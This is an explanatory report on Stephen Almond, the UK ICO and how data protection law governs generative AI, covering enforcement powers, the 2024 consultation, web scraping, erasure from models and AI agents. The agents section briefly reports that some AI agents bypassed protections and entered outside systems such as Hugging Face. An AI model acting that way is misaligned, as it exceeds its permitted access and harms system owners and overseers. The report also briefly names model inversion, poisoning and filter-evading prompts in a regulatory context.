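# Stephen Almond and the Regulation of AI under UK Data Protection Law

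## Who is Stephen Almond, and what powers did his office have over AI?

Stephen Almond, a specialist in technology regulation, was Executive Director for Regulatory Risk at the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) from 2023 to 2025. The ICO was the country's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over its work. As executive director, Almond was the ICO's most frequent public voice on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or other content. He now works for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by its corporate members.

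His statements mattered because the ICO enforced a law that applies to almost any AI system that uses information about people, whether a bank or a games company runs it. That law is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law. The UK has no single AI regulator and leaves AI to its existing regulators, most of which cover one industry. In February 2024 John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, said, "There is a UK AI Regulation - It is called the UK GDPR", a line quoted at the top of Chartable's podcast listing *Stephen Almond (ICO)*.

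Almond's authority came from the Commissioner, to whom the law gave every power personally. He was one of several executives working under the Commissioner. The ICO's *Annual Report and Accounts* for 2024/25 lists him on the executive team but not on the Management Board or the Regulatory Committee, which oversaw how the ICO made regulatory decisions. When he told developers what the regulator expected, he was giving its interpretation of the law. A company that disagreed could wait for a formal notice and appeal against it.

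### From better regulation to the ICO

Almond studied business mathematics and statistics at the London School of Economics and applied statistics at Oxford, according to CIPL's staff biography, *Stephen Almond*. He then spent about a decade in government, including two years as Head of Strategy and Innovation at the Better Regulation Executive, a unit of the business department that works on how government makes and reviews its rules. There, as ICO (2021) noted when it hired him, he led the team behind the white paper on regulation for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular label for a wave of technologies including AI and robotics. He also worked on the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which, according to The AI Summit London's conference profile, *Stephen Almond*, paid for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

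He moved from government to the World Economic Forum, where he ran a programme that encouraged governments and regulators to change how they handle new technology. His biographies repeatedly describe his goal as a more "agile, innovation-enabling" approach. When he joined the ICO, his career had been in making regulation more accommodating to new technology, not in privacy campaigning or enforcement law.

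The ICO announced him as Director of Technology and Innovation in February 2021. His directorate had recently worked on COVID-19 contact tracing and the design of safer online services for children. It already treated AI as a priority and had a framework for auditing AI systems. In 2023 he moved up to the regulatory risk post, where he was also the sponsor of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which UK regulators with digital responsibilities coordinate their work.

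The ICO's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) described Almond's job as a fixed-term appointment and said the office expected to fill the role permanently the following year. A year later, the ICO still listed the post as interim.

### Departure, and who pays for CIPL

Accounts differ on whether Almond stepped down in July or September 2025, but the evidence supports September. *Centre for Information Policy Leadership Announces Agreement with Stephen Almond to Join* (2025), published on 17 July, said he would start at CIPL in September, after his ICO role had ended. Figueiredo (2025), in *UK privacy regulator sees second senior exit with Almond departing in September*, reported the same month for his departure. The ICO's 2024/25 annual report records a Stephen leaving on 17 July, but this was Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner in charge of regulatory supervision. The report does not mention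 Almond's exit.

Almond's successor was William Malcolm, a senior director at Google who had led its international privacy legal team. *UK privacy regulator hires Google senior director amid executive turnover* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that he was due to start on 26 August 2025. His ICO title was Executive Director for Regulatory Risk and Innovation, in which the words "and Innovation" were new.

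A group of companies and the law firm now called Hunton Andrews Kurth founded CIPL in 2001. Almond is its Vice President of Policy and Consulting, so he writes on policy and leads its consulting work for companies and public bodies. According to CIPL's membership page, members pay for its work and Hunton subsidises it. The members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple and TikTok, as well as Snap, Meta and LinkedIn, three companies that the ICO pressed over AI while Almond worked there.

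None of this is evidence that either man skewed a decision. Regulators and companies both have good reason to hire people who understand the other. But people moved in both directions between the regulator and industry in a single summer, and the funding of the organisation Almond speaks for is relevant when weighing what he has said since September 2025.

### The law, seen from a shop with a chatbot

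An online shoe shop, for example, can buy a chatbot from a software company and put it on its website without anyone's permission. Data protection law has no general licensing stage, so the regulator will usually hear about a product only after people have started using it. But the shop has legal duties as soon as the chatbot starts processing personal data.

The UK GDPR, as quoted in ICO's *What is personal data*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A customer who types in a name and an order number has supplied personal data. A visitor who gives no name may have done so too, because an internet address or a cookie identifier can be enough to single a person out, as ICO's *What is personal information* explains. The law still applies to information that has been published. A customer's signed review of the shop on a public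 website is still personal data, which matters a great deal for companies that train AI on text copied from the web.

The shop is the controller because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. The software company is a processor if it handles the chats only on the shop's behalf. But if it keeps the chats to train its next model, it has made its own decision about the data, so it becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties.

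Every controller needs a lawful basis, one of the legal grounds for using personal data. To track a parcel, the shop can rely on its contract with the customer. For a marketing newsletter, it may ask for consent. To read old conversations and find the chatbot's mistakes, it would probably rely on legitimate interests, the most flexible ground and the one that matters most for AI. This ground has three parts. The shop must have a real interest, such as reducing wrong answers. It must need the chats for that purpose, which it may not if chats stripped of names and order numbers would work as well. And the customers' interests must not override the shop's. A customer who mentioned a knee operation while returning shoes might well object to staff reading about it, and health information also has extra legal protection.

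A controller must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The DPIA is a written account of the risks and the safeguards against them. A chatbot that only reports delivery times might not need one, but a chatbot that builds profiles of customers, or that children are likely to confide in, probably would. If the assessment leaves a high risk that the shop cannot reduce, the shop must consult the regulator before going ahead. This is the closest thing in the law to a pre-launch check, and it relies on the shop to judge its own product honestly.

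### What the regulator can do

If the shop gets this wrong, the regulator has a range of responses. The *Data Protection Act 2018* names four formal notices, for information, assessment, enforcement and penalties. Around them sit softer measures, several of which the law firm RPC lists in RPC's *ICO consults on revised data protection enforcement procedural guidance*. In rising order of force, the main tools are these:

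| Tool | What it means for the shop | Can it stop the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The regulator publishes its reading of the law | No |
| Informal request | The regulator asks for answers or changes, without compulsion | Only if the shop agrees |
| Information notice | The shop must hand over information | No |
| Audit | The shop can agree to one, or an assessment notice can compel it to open its premises and records | No |
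| Reprimand | The regulator formally states that the shop broke the law | No |
| Enforcement notice | The shop must take set steps, or stop using the data | Yes |
| Fine (penalty notice) | The shop pays up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Not by itself |

If a company ignores an information notice, the regulator can ask a court to order disclosure, according to *Secret Diaries of the ICO*, a guide to the regulator's powers. The ICO's *Data Protection Fining Guidance* says it can also fine a company for failing to comply with an information, assessment or enforcement notice. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added to these powers, and the regulator can now, for instance, summon people to an interview.

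The enforcement notice is the tool that can take a product off the market. It can ban a particular use of personal data or all use of it, and a chatbot cannot work without processing what its users type. The process is also slow. The regulator normally begins with a preliminary enforcement notice, which gives its provisional findings, tells the organisation what it may order and invites a reply. The ICO took this step against Snap in 2023. If a final notice follows, the organisation can appeal to a tribunal and ordinarily need not comply until the appeal is over. In urgent cases, the regulator can demand compliance after as little as 24 hours.

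A fine punishes a breach and deters further ones, but the company can keep offering the product unless the regulator also issues an enforcement notice. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a shop turning over £2 million a year, 4% is only £80,000, so the maximum is £17.5 million. For a company turning over £100 billion, the maximum is £4 billion. Actual fines have been far below what the largest firms could face.

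In 2024/25, Almond's last full year at the ICO, the office issued no UK GDPR enforcement notices. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024/25*, saw this as part of a "severe and serious weakening" of the regulation that Parliament had promised. Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *The ICO at a turning point*, count two enforcement notices and eight fines totalling £32.4 million in the following year. The six fines they name concern children's data or the security of records, and none was for training or running an AI model. Bishop and colleagues leave open whether the rise reflects a change of policy or only several investigations finishing in the same year.

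The ICO responded to such counts by arguing that changed behaviour matters more than the number of penalties. This argument has some merit, since a company that changes its product after a phone call won't appear in a count of formal notices. But informal pressure works largely because the ICO has formal powers it could use instead. The law firm Jenner & Block argues in *The ICO at a Crossroads* (2026) that sophisticated organisations learn to manage a regulator that always picks the softer option. By the end of 2024/25, the ICO also rated the risk that it could not keep up with AI as high as any other on its corporate risk register.

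### From one Commissioner to a board

Throughout Almond's time the ICO was a corporation sole, meaning that a single office-holder was legally the institution. The Commissioner could overrule the Management Board's votes, but the ICO recorded no case of this in 2024/25. Edwards resigned on 19 June 2026, after an independent workplace investigation found that he had a case to answer (ICO, 2026).

Under the 2025 Act, the Information Commission took over the regulator's functions on 30 September 2026, six months later than planned. Its executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions. DCMS, the sponsoring department, said in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the regulator's role and powers stay the same. Paul Arnold, formerly Edwards's deputy, leads the Commission as interim chief executive, with seven new non-executive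 members. At the handover, the government was still looking for a chair. Nicola Wood, the senior non-executive on the old board, had welcomed the reform in the ICO's *Senior Independent Director's report* because it would bring the office into line with most other UK regulators and make its accountability clearer.

The Act also gave the regulator a new principal objective, which is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. The regulator must also have regard to innovation and competition, to crime prevention and public and national security, and to the fact that children merit specific protection. The innovation duty is close to what Almond had been urging on regulators since before he joined the ICO. It is not yet clear how the regulator will weigh that duty against the protection of individuals in a hard AI case.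 An early sign will be the statutory code of practice on AI, which the ICO began to prepare under the Act and the Commission has inherited. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which they do not have to do with ordinary guidance.

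## Why did Almond argue that existing law and regulators could govern AI?

Almond defended a policy set out in a government white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers rejected a central AI regulator and split the work among existing regulators, as Decision Marketing's *ICO bares teeth in battle for regulation of AI industry* reported a week later. Under this regulator-led approach, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans answers to the financial regulator for how it treats customers and to the data protection regulator for how it uses their records. Ministers said they wanted responsible innovation and public trust. They also had an economic interest in the AI industry, which, according to the white paper, employed more than 50,000 people and added £3.7 billion a year to the economy.

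The UK still has no general AI statute, but the government now defends that arrangement less confidently. "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," a spokesperson said in September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October ministers proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). By December they wanted an international agreement before any dedicated domestic law, and planned to pursue that agreement through the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Days later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing of advanced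 models. He argued in an interview that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it regulated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). That position is hard to reconcile with the October clause, and Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

### The argument

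Almond set out the core of his case on 3 April 2023 in an ICO blog post, *Generative AI* (2023). Days earlier, many academics and technology experts had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. Almond mentioned the letter but took no side on the pause. He asked readers to "take a step back" and look at how the technology was using personal data.

Companies that build or use generative AI often process personal data, some of it copied from public websites. Almond argued that data protection law applies whenever they do, because "while the technology is novel, the principles of data protection law remain the same". A rule against holding more information than you need, for instance, applies to both a filing cabinet and a language model. Developers therefore already had legal duties. "This isn't optional," Almond wrote. He turned those duties into eight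 questions for developers to answer, which the regulator could start asking at once.

If the premises are right, AI was never unregulated, and a regulator that waited for an AI statute would be neglecting its job. Ministers accept the second premise too. In a written answer from November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the data protection framework as "technology-neutral". But the premises don't show that existing regulators are enough, or that the country would be worse off with a specialist one. Almond needed a further premise for that, which he gave in an interview in Australia in late 2023.

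AI is a general-purpose technology, he told Mason, in *Regulators urged to get proactive on generative AI*, so its risks depend on where people use it. "AI in medicine needs different scrutiny compared to AI in a cinema." A body that already understands hospitals should then be better placed to supervise hospital AI than a new body that understands AI in general. Almond also conceded a good deal. There would be risks that nobody had identified yet, he said, and legislation would have to close some gaps. What he opposed was "one giant regime" covering everything. (InnovationAus produced the article in partnership with the British Consulate General in Melbourne, so it was a friendly place to explain British policy.)

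Almond's position is more modest than Edwards's claim that the UK's AI regulation *is* the UK GDPR. The title of his 2024 interview on the podcast *Masters of Privacy*, as listed by Chartable, calls data protection law "a primary tool to ensure AI governance", which leaves room for other tools.

By January 2025 his emphasis had moved towards growth. The government had just published its AI Action Plan, which aimed to speed up the use of AI across the economy. Almond welcomed it in the ICO's *Statement in response to AI Action Plan* (2025), saying that data protection was "essential to realising this opportunity" because it let the public trust AI. He spoke of giving businesses certainty and did not mention enforcement. That omission may not mean much, since a regulator is unlikely to threaten enforcement when welcoming a government plan. Still, the claim that data protection helps AI to spread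 differs from the claim that it already binds AI, and needs its own evidence.

### Help for developers

Almond combined warnings about the law with offers of help. His April 2023 post pointed developers to two existing services, the ICO's Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Advice. Innovation Advice answered specific questions about data protection law, and Almond told Mason that companies would have a reply within 15 working days. The ICO was also piloting a joint service with other members of the DRCF for firms whose products raised questions for several regulators. In his January 2025 statement, Almond pointed businesses to the DRCF's AI and Digital Hub.

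The regulator-led approach needs something of this kind because a start-up building a chatbot for personal loans might have to satisfy both the financial regulator and the ICO, which can give different answers. Almond's successor, William Malcolm, acknowledged the problem in evidence to Parliament on 4 February 2026. He said industry sometimes complained that a sandbox run by one regulator did not answer all of its questions, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), a transcript that witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct. He wanted some sandboxes run jointly by several regulators and others for groups of companies with the same problem. The DRCF had opened a Thematic Innovation Hub in October 2025, with AI agents as its first topic, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*.

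It is harder to say how much difference the services made. Malcolm told the committee that the ICO had run its sandbox for five years and that it was working, but he did not say how many firms or products it had helped. Almond gave no figures either in his 2023 post or his 2025 statement. The 15-day promise is a standard of service and does not show how many developers asked for advice or changed anything after getting it.

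### Harms without personal data

Data protection law covers only personal data. If someone asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the exchange might reveal a little about that person, but the danger would have nothing to do with privacy. The ICO has also said that it cannot rule on copyright.

Other regulators cover some of these issues, as the white paper intended, but gaps remain. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that some AI chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within online safety law. He knew of no UK body that regulated false but legal content, except where it harms children. When asked whether a remit limited to personal data was too narrow for AI, Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models", the large general models on which developers build other products.

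*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. They include the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its release on safety grounds, and of any duty to report serious incidents. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Almond could fairly answer that he had predicted gaps, but his point about context is weakest for these ones because they concern what a model can do before anyone has put it to a particular use. For example, instructions for making a pathogen are equally dangerous whether they come from a cinema's chatbot or a hospital's.

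### The case for an AI law

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, argued for a specialist regulator by comparing AI with medicines. She said that drugs do enormous good and can do great damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator merely because it had other laws on privacy and human rights. She asked the three regulators in front of her whether any of them could refuse to approve a new AI product. Malcolm said the ICO had "no veto as such", though organisations had to consult it about some high-risk uses.

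Her committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, went on to recommend both an AI Bill and a new regulator in its report of 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called the existing law "patchy and confused" and pointed out that no single body coordinates the regulators. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, so they cannot complain. Large developers can also push legal liability onto the businesses that use their products, even though those businesses are usually less able to find and fix a fault. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. The government was due to reply by 14 November but had not published a response by 1 December, when campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

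Breeze gave the committee probably the best reply in support of Almond's position, although he called the question a live debate. He suggested that if AI resembles electricity, it makes sense to regulate it through its uses, as Parliament does with other general-purpose technologies, but if it is closer to pharmaceuticals, it may need more specific regulation. Almond's remark about medicine and cinemas puts him on the electricity side. He could add that data protection law already applies to developers, as controllers of their training data, as well as to their customers. But Ofcom regulates AI only where people use it in the sectors it covers.

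That reply works better against a new regulator than against a new law. Parliament could give existing regulators the power to approve high-risk systems, or make developers share liability, without creating a giant regime, and Almond's concession about gaps is consistent with such changes. His approach also depends on funding, because existing law has little advantage over a future statute if nobody can afford to enforce it. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the committee that her organisation's budget had been stuck at £17.1 million since 2012. She also said that police first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was only now looking at how to regulate it.

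### The case that the law already asks too much

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that data protection law already burdens AI. In a mild version, consultants in TechRound warn of uncertainty for start-ups without a specialist lawyer and more friction than in the United States. A much stronger version follows from what the regulator has admitted.

People have a right to ask a company to delete their data, but Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it may not be possible to delete it from a model. Developers then have to argue about whether filters and blocks are good enough. The law also requires them to use no more personal data than they need, yet a model trained on less data may be more biased. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the Information Commission acknowledged in October 2026 that current methods of training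 foundation models make it technically hard to comply, and said it was taking up the limits of the law with the government. A developer who cannot fully comply has to rely on the regulator's tolerance, although Almond had promised a "clear roadmap" in April 2023.

Almond responded to complaints about cost by arguing that careful planning saves money. "It's so much easier if you get it right the first time," he told Mason, compared with paying to retrain a model. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that a developer can foresee, such as failing to record where its data came from. It is less persuasive for deletion, where the regulator is still working out what developers should do.

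He could also appeal to public trust. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) records a parliamentary event in June 2025 at which Edwards said the ICO was there to provide guardrails so that organisations could invest in AI while keeping people safe. Lewis Keating of the consultancy Deloitte cited his firm's finding that only half of citizens trust organisations to use AI responsibly, and said people won't use AI that they don't trust. The finding shows a lot of distrust, but it doesn't show whether stricter data protection would reduce that distrust enough to justify the cost, or at all.

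### AI agents

AI agents are a hard test for Almond's argument. These systems can carry out a task in several steps, using tools and websites with little human supervision. Most of the law, however, assumes that a person or an organisation made each decision. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* asks whether such law can apply coherently to machines this independent.

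The regulator has applied much the same reasoning to AI agents. In January 2026, the ICO wrote in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of an early report on agents, that an AI system's agency does not remove an organisation's responsibility for the data. In March, the four DRCF regulators agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply to agents. On 8 October, the Information Commission, still publishing under the ICO's name, announced that it had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and got into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quoted Richard Nevinson, the regulator's Director of Technology Regulation, as saying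 that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Almond had written in 2023 that there could be "no excuse" for getting the privacy implications of generative AI wrong.

Nevinson's principle rules out the defence that nobody is responsible because the machine did it, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Suppose the shoe shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that handles returns. The agent reads a customer's messages, books a courier and issues a refund, using one company's model and other companies' tools. If it sends the customer's address to a business that doesn't need it, the shop cannot blame the software. But the agent's developer may have decided how it shares data, and so may be a controller too. Malcolm told the human rights committee that it is often hard to see where in such a chain someone takes a decision, or even whether that happens in the UK.

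The regulator asked for help with this problem on the day it announced its enquiries. Its 37-page call for evidence covered six themes, from security to lawful basis, and closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that the call creates no binding rules but will feed into guidance and the planned statutory code. In a second article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests for evidence. The regulator asked, for example, what developers should tell their customers so that each side can work out whether it is a controller or a processor, and how companies can keep records of an agent's actions that nobody can secretly alter. It also asked whether uncertainty about data protection had delayed or stopped anyone from using agents. "Policy alone can't address many of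 the challenges," it admitted, adding that organisations would also need technical solutions.

The principles carry over to agents, as Almond said they would, but the Information Commission is still collecting the evidence it needs to say what they require in practice. Its remit also remains limited to personal data. Data protection law plainly applies if an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and reads patient records, but the Commission has no data protection breach to pursue if an agent breaks into a factory's control system and shuts down a production line without touching anyone's personal data.

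## What did Almond and the ICO say the law requires of generative AI?

Almond's eight questions of April 2023 were a first attempt to set out what data protection law requires of generative AI developers. The ICO consulted on some of the answers in 2024. Two of the questions, on the lawful basis for training and on people's rights, proved much harder than the rest for any company that trains on web text.

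### The eight questions

The first two questions cover legal grounds and responsibility. A developer must identify a lawful basis for using personal data and know whether it is a controller, a processor or a joint controller, which shares decisions about the data with another organisation. In the ICO post, Almond wrote that anyone developing generative AI with personal data has a controller's obligations. A business that uses or adapts somebody else's model might be any of the three.

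The third question is about the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The developer must prepare it before processing any personal data, which for a model means before training, not just before launch. The developer must also update it as the system changes. The ICO's later case against Snap was about the company's DPIA.

The fourth requirement is transparency. A company must publish information about how it uses personal data unless an exemption applies, and must also tell people directly unless that would take disproportionate effort. A developer that has copied text written by millions of strangers will usually put a notice on its website, where few of them will see it.

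The fifth question, on security, covers ordinary leaks and some attacks specific to AI. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in that data, which is damaging if the data came from an addiction clinic, for example. In data poisoning, an attacker plants bad material for a model to learn from. The sixth question is how the company will limit itself to the data it needs for its stated purpose.

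The last two concern the rights of individuals. People can ask the company for a copy of their data, or ask it to correct or erase the data, and the company must be able to respond. They have further rights when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Almond's example was a major healthcare diagnosis.

Parliament has since loosened the rule behind that eighth question. In 2023 an organisation could not leave such a decision to software unless an exception applied, such as the person's explicit consent. The main data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. The regulator called the new approach a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults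 on draft automated decision making guidance*. The tight restrictions now cover only decisions that use special category data, the legal term for sensitive information such as health, religion or sexual orientation, so they would still apply to the diagnosis in Almond's example. For other decisions a company can rely on legitimate interests, as Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) explains. A lender can therefore let a model refuse loans on the basis of income and payment history, provided applicants can challenge the refusal.

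A company can't avoid these rules by having an employee approve automated decisions without properly reviewing them. Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon* describes organisations that claimed a person reviewed their automated hiring decisions, although the review was often superficial or inconsistent. Applicants did not know that software was effectively making the decisions.

### A cinema and a clinic

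The right answers to these questions depend on the setting. In remarks for a Politico event on 15 June 2023, published in the ICO's *Don’t be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023), Almond said that a chatbot helping customers at a cinema raises different questions from one at a sexual health clinic, even if the underlying technology is identical.

The clinic's chatbot may collect details of symptoms and sexual partners, while the cinema's may collect only booking details. The clinic therefore needs an additional legal condition for using health data, tighter security and a good reason for keeping any conversation. Almond expected the business itself to show how it had dealt with the risks of its own setting, rather than simply point to the developer's paperwork. He said the ICO would check whether businesses had done this before introducing generative AI.

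### The 2024 consultation

The ICO opened a consultation on generative AI on 15 January 2024. Almond said it would help give industry "certainty regarding its obligations", Compliance Week reported. The consultation had five chapters, published between January and August, on the lawful basis for web scraping, the purposes of processing, accuracy, individual rights and responsibility along the supply chain.

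The ICO (2024) heard from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. Responses fell over the year, from 93 for the first chapter to 17 for the last. Creative industries were the largest group in every chapter except the fifth. The ICO also counted how many survey respondents agreed with it, but some of these counts are too small to be informative. On individual rights, for example, three out of six agreed.

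In its December response, the ICO kept its positions on three subjects, the first of which was purpose. It said that training a model and building a product on it are separate purposes, and that a developer must define each one specifically. Developers objected that they can't foresee everything customers will do with a general model. Civil society groups thought that "developing a model" was too vague to count as a purpose. The ICO said it would consider adding worked examples to its guidance.

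The ICO said that how accurate a generative AI model must be depends on its use. A model that suggests plots for novels can invent things, but one that people consult for facts needs to be right far more often. A large developer replied that nobody could verify every personal detail in a training set. The ICO accepted that there were limits, but still expected developers to know how accurate their data was and to be open about it.

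The third subject was who counts as a controller. The ICO looks at who actually makes the decisions, regardless of the contract's terms. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has already chosen the training data, the design and the safeguards, so it will probably share responsibility with the businesses that use the model. Some respondents suggested that a developer could be only a processor when it used a client's data to improve its own model, because the client would benefit too, but the ICO rejected this.

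It also dismissed several general defences. Developers can't avoid the law by saying that they never meant to collect personal data, and there is no exemption for AI. They also shouldn't assume that court rulings on search engines will protect them. A search engine points people to information and lets them have results about themselves removed, whereas a generative model produces something new and makes removal difficult.

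The ICO revised its positions on the other two subjects, web scraping and individual rights.

### Why only legitimate interests is left

UK law offered six lawful bases in 2024, and the ICO concluded that five of them were unlikely to work for training on scraped data. Of those five, creative workers raised consent most often. But a developer has no relationship with the people whose words it copies, and those people could not have foreseen this use when they posted. People must also be able to withdraw consent, which is hardly possible if removing their data means training the model again.

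The other four lawful bases are easier to rule out. The people in the data have no contract with the developer, and no law requires it to scrape. The "vital interests" basis roughly requires saving someone's life, which training a model does not do. The "public task" basis covers work set out in law or done as part of an official role, so it does not cover a commercial developer and would very rarely cover a public one.

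That left legitimate interests, the ground Meta later relied on to train on its users' posts. The developer still has to pass all three parts of the test. The 2025 Act has since added a separate basis called "recognised legitimate interests". According to Bevan Brittan, it needs no balancing test but is for listed activities, such as those necessary for national security.

### The test applied to a scraped forum

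Suppose a company called Fernway copies 50 million posts from public forums to train a chatbot. Some of the forums are about gardening, others about divorce or chronic illness. In one post from 2014, a woman describes leaving her husband and mentions her job and the town she lives in.

Fernway first needs a legitimate interest. The ICO does not forbid generic interests, so Fernway could say "innovation", but this would weaken its case later. The ICO wants evidence that a technology benefits society, and does not accept that it does just because it is new. "A chatbot that helps small firms write letters" is a better answer, because someone can ask how useful the chatbot is and whether it needs the woman's post.

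The next requirement is necessity, and the consultation changed the ICO's mind about it. In January 2024 the ICO thought that most generative AI training probably required data on the scale that scraping provides. Developers agreed, saying that models need enormous quantities of text and that varied text improves their performance and reduces bias. The creative industries answered that developers could license material from publishers, and the ICO received evidence of publishers who collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. Some respondents also suggested synthetic data, which a model generates to imitate real data, but making it requires real data, and the ICO was not sure that enough could be made.

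By December the ICO no longer took it as settled that scraping was necessary. It told developers to look for other sources where possible and, if they still scraped, to explain why those sources were unsuitable. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response* called this position "more robust". If a forum's owner offers Fernway an archive from members who know about AI training, and Fernway scrapes instead, it will have to show why it could not use the archive. It might say that the archive is too small or covers too few subjects, but it would need evidence.

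Neither side proved its case. Some licensed data exists, but there may not be enough of it to train a large model. A good model might also be possible without scraped text, even though today's models use it. The ICO put the burden of proof on developers, so this uncertainty counted against them. The ICO also acknowledged that limiting scraping would probably harm developers more than it helped them.

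Even if Fernway needs the posts, it could fail the balancing test. The woman has never heard of Fernway, so she can't object or ask for anything. This is invisible processing, which the ICO treats as high risk. The ICO also says that common practice does not determine what people reasonably expect, especially when a company uses their words years later for something different. This weakens any argument from Fernway that everybody knows AI companies scrape the web.

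Fernway's best hope is to be much more open. Developers told the ICO that contacting every person would be disproportionate and that a public notice mentioning "publicly accessible information" was enough. The ICO wanted information specific enough for people and publishers to understand what personal data a developer had collected. Fernway would help its case considerably by listing the forums and dates and giving people a working way to object before training starts.

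Other safeguards count for less. If Fernway lets other companies download its model, it can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but this counts only if the licence contains real data protection terms and Fernway makes sure users follow them. Respondents proposed many technical protections, but the ICO said it had too little verifiable evidence to judge whether they worked. The ICO also wanted developers to consider financial harm, such as a fashion model losing work to a digital copy of herself.

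The ICO said that developers who are not open about scraping "may struggle" to pass the balancing test, but it did not say that scraping was unlawful. Fernway therefore knows what it has to prove, but not how much evidence it needs.

Posts on the illness forum about a person's health are special category data, so a developer must also meet a condition under Article 9 of the UK GDPR to use them. Civil society groups doubted that any developer training a model could do so. The ICO said only that it was scrutinising the matter and that a developer's lack of intent would make no difference.

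Nearly two years later, Jameson wrote in *Mind the gap*, an October 2026 comparison of the UK and EU positions, that there was still no Article 9 condition that fit model training neatly. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, would sometimes excuse a developer that collected sensitive data by accident. One requirement is that the processing resembles a search engine's, a comparison the ICO had warned developers not to rely on.

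### Erasing a person from a model

Suppose the woman does find out and asks Fernway to erase her post. Fernway can easily delete it from the stored training data, but removing it from the trained model is harder. Training makes tiny adjustments to billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting text. Each document's influence is spread across these parameters, so the model has no separate entry for her post that Fernway could find and delete. Yet the right prompt may still make the model reproduce what she wrote.

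One remedy is to retrain the model without her post. This works, but the ICO called retraining extremely costly and slow, and another request might require it again the next day. Another remedy is machine unlearning, which adjusts the model's parameters to remove the influence of particular data. The ICO said that current techniques did not scale to large generative models, and the responses it received were mostly theoretical.

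Developers preferred output filters, which check a model's answers before users see them and can block any that contain the woman's name. Civil society groups replied that people can get round filters with carefully worded prompts. The ICO partly agreed, saying that filters might not be sufficient because "they do not actually remove the data from the model". It said organisations must be able to handle requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model as well.

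Much depends on that "if". Some developers argued that their models do not store personal data. The ICO pointed out that its guidance had said since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data, but thought more research was needed on when and how a generative model might reveal its training data. The regulator set out its position on the question in October 2026, as Stan reported. According to Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, the regulator cited increasing reports of people extracting training data from models and warned that such data could include passwords and email signatures.

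The right to erasure is not absolute, so Fernway could still refuse the woman's request if it had an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data. It could not use that exception if she proved that the data about her was wrong and asked for a correction. Some trade bodies proposed relying on Article 11, which relaxes certain duties when a company can't identify the person concerned. The ICO warned against interpreting it too broadly. Fernway would have to show that it could not identify her, and give her the chance to supply details that would help it do so.

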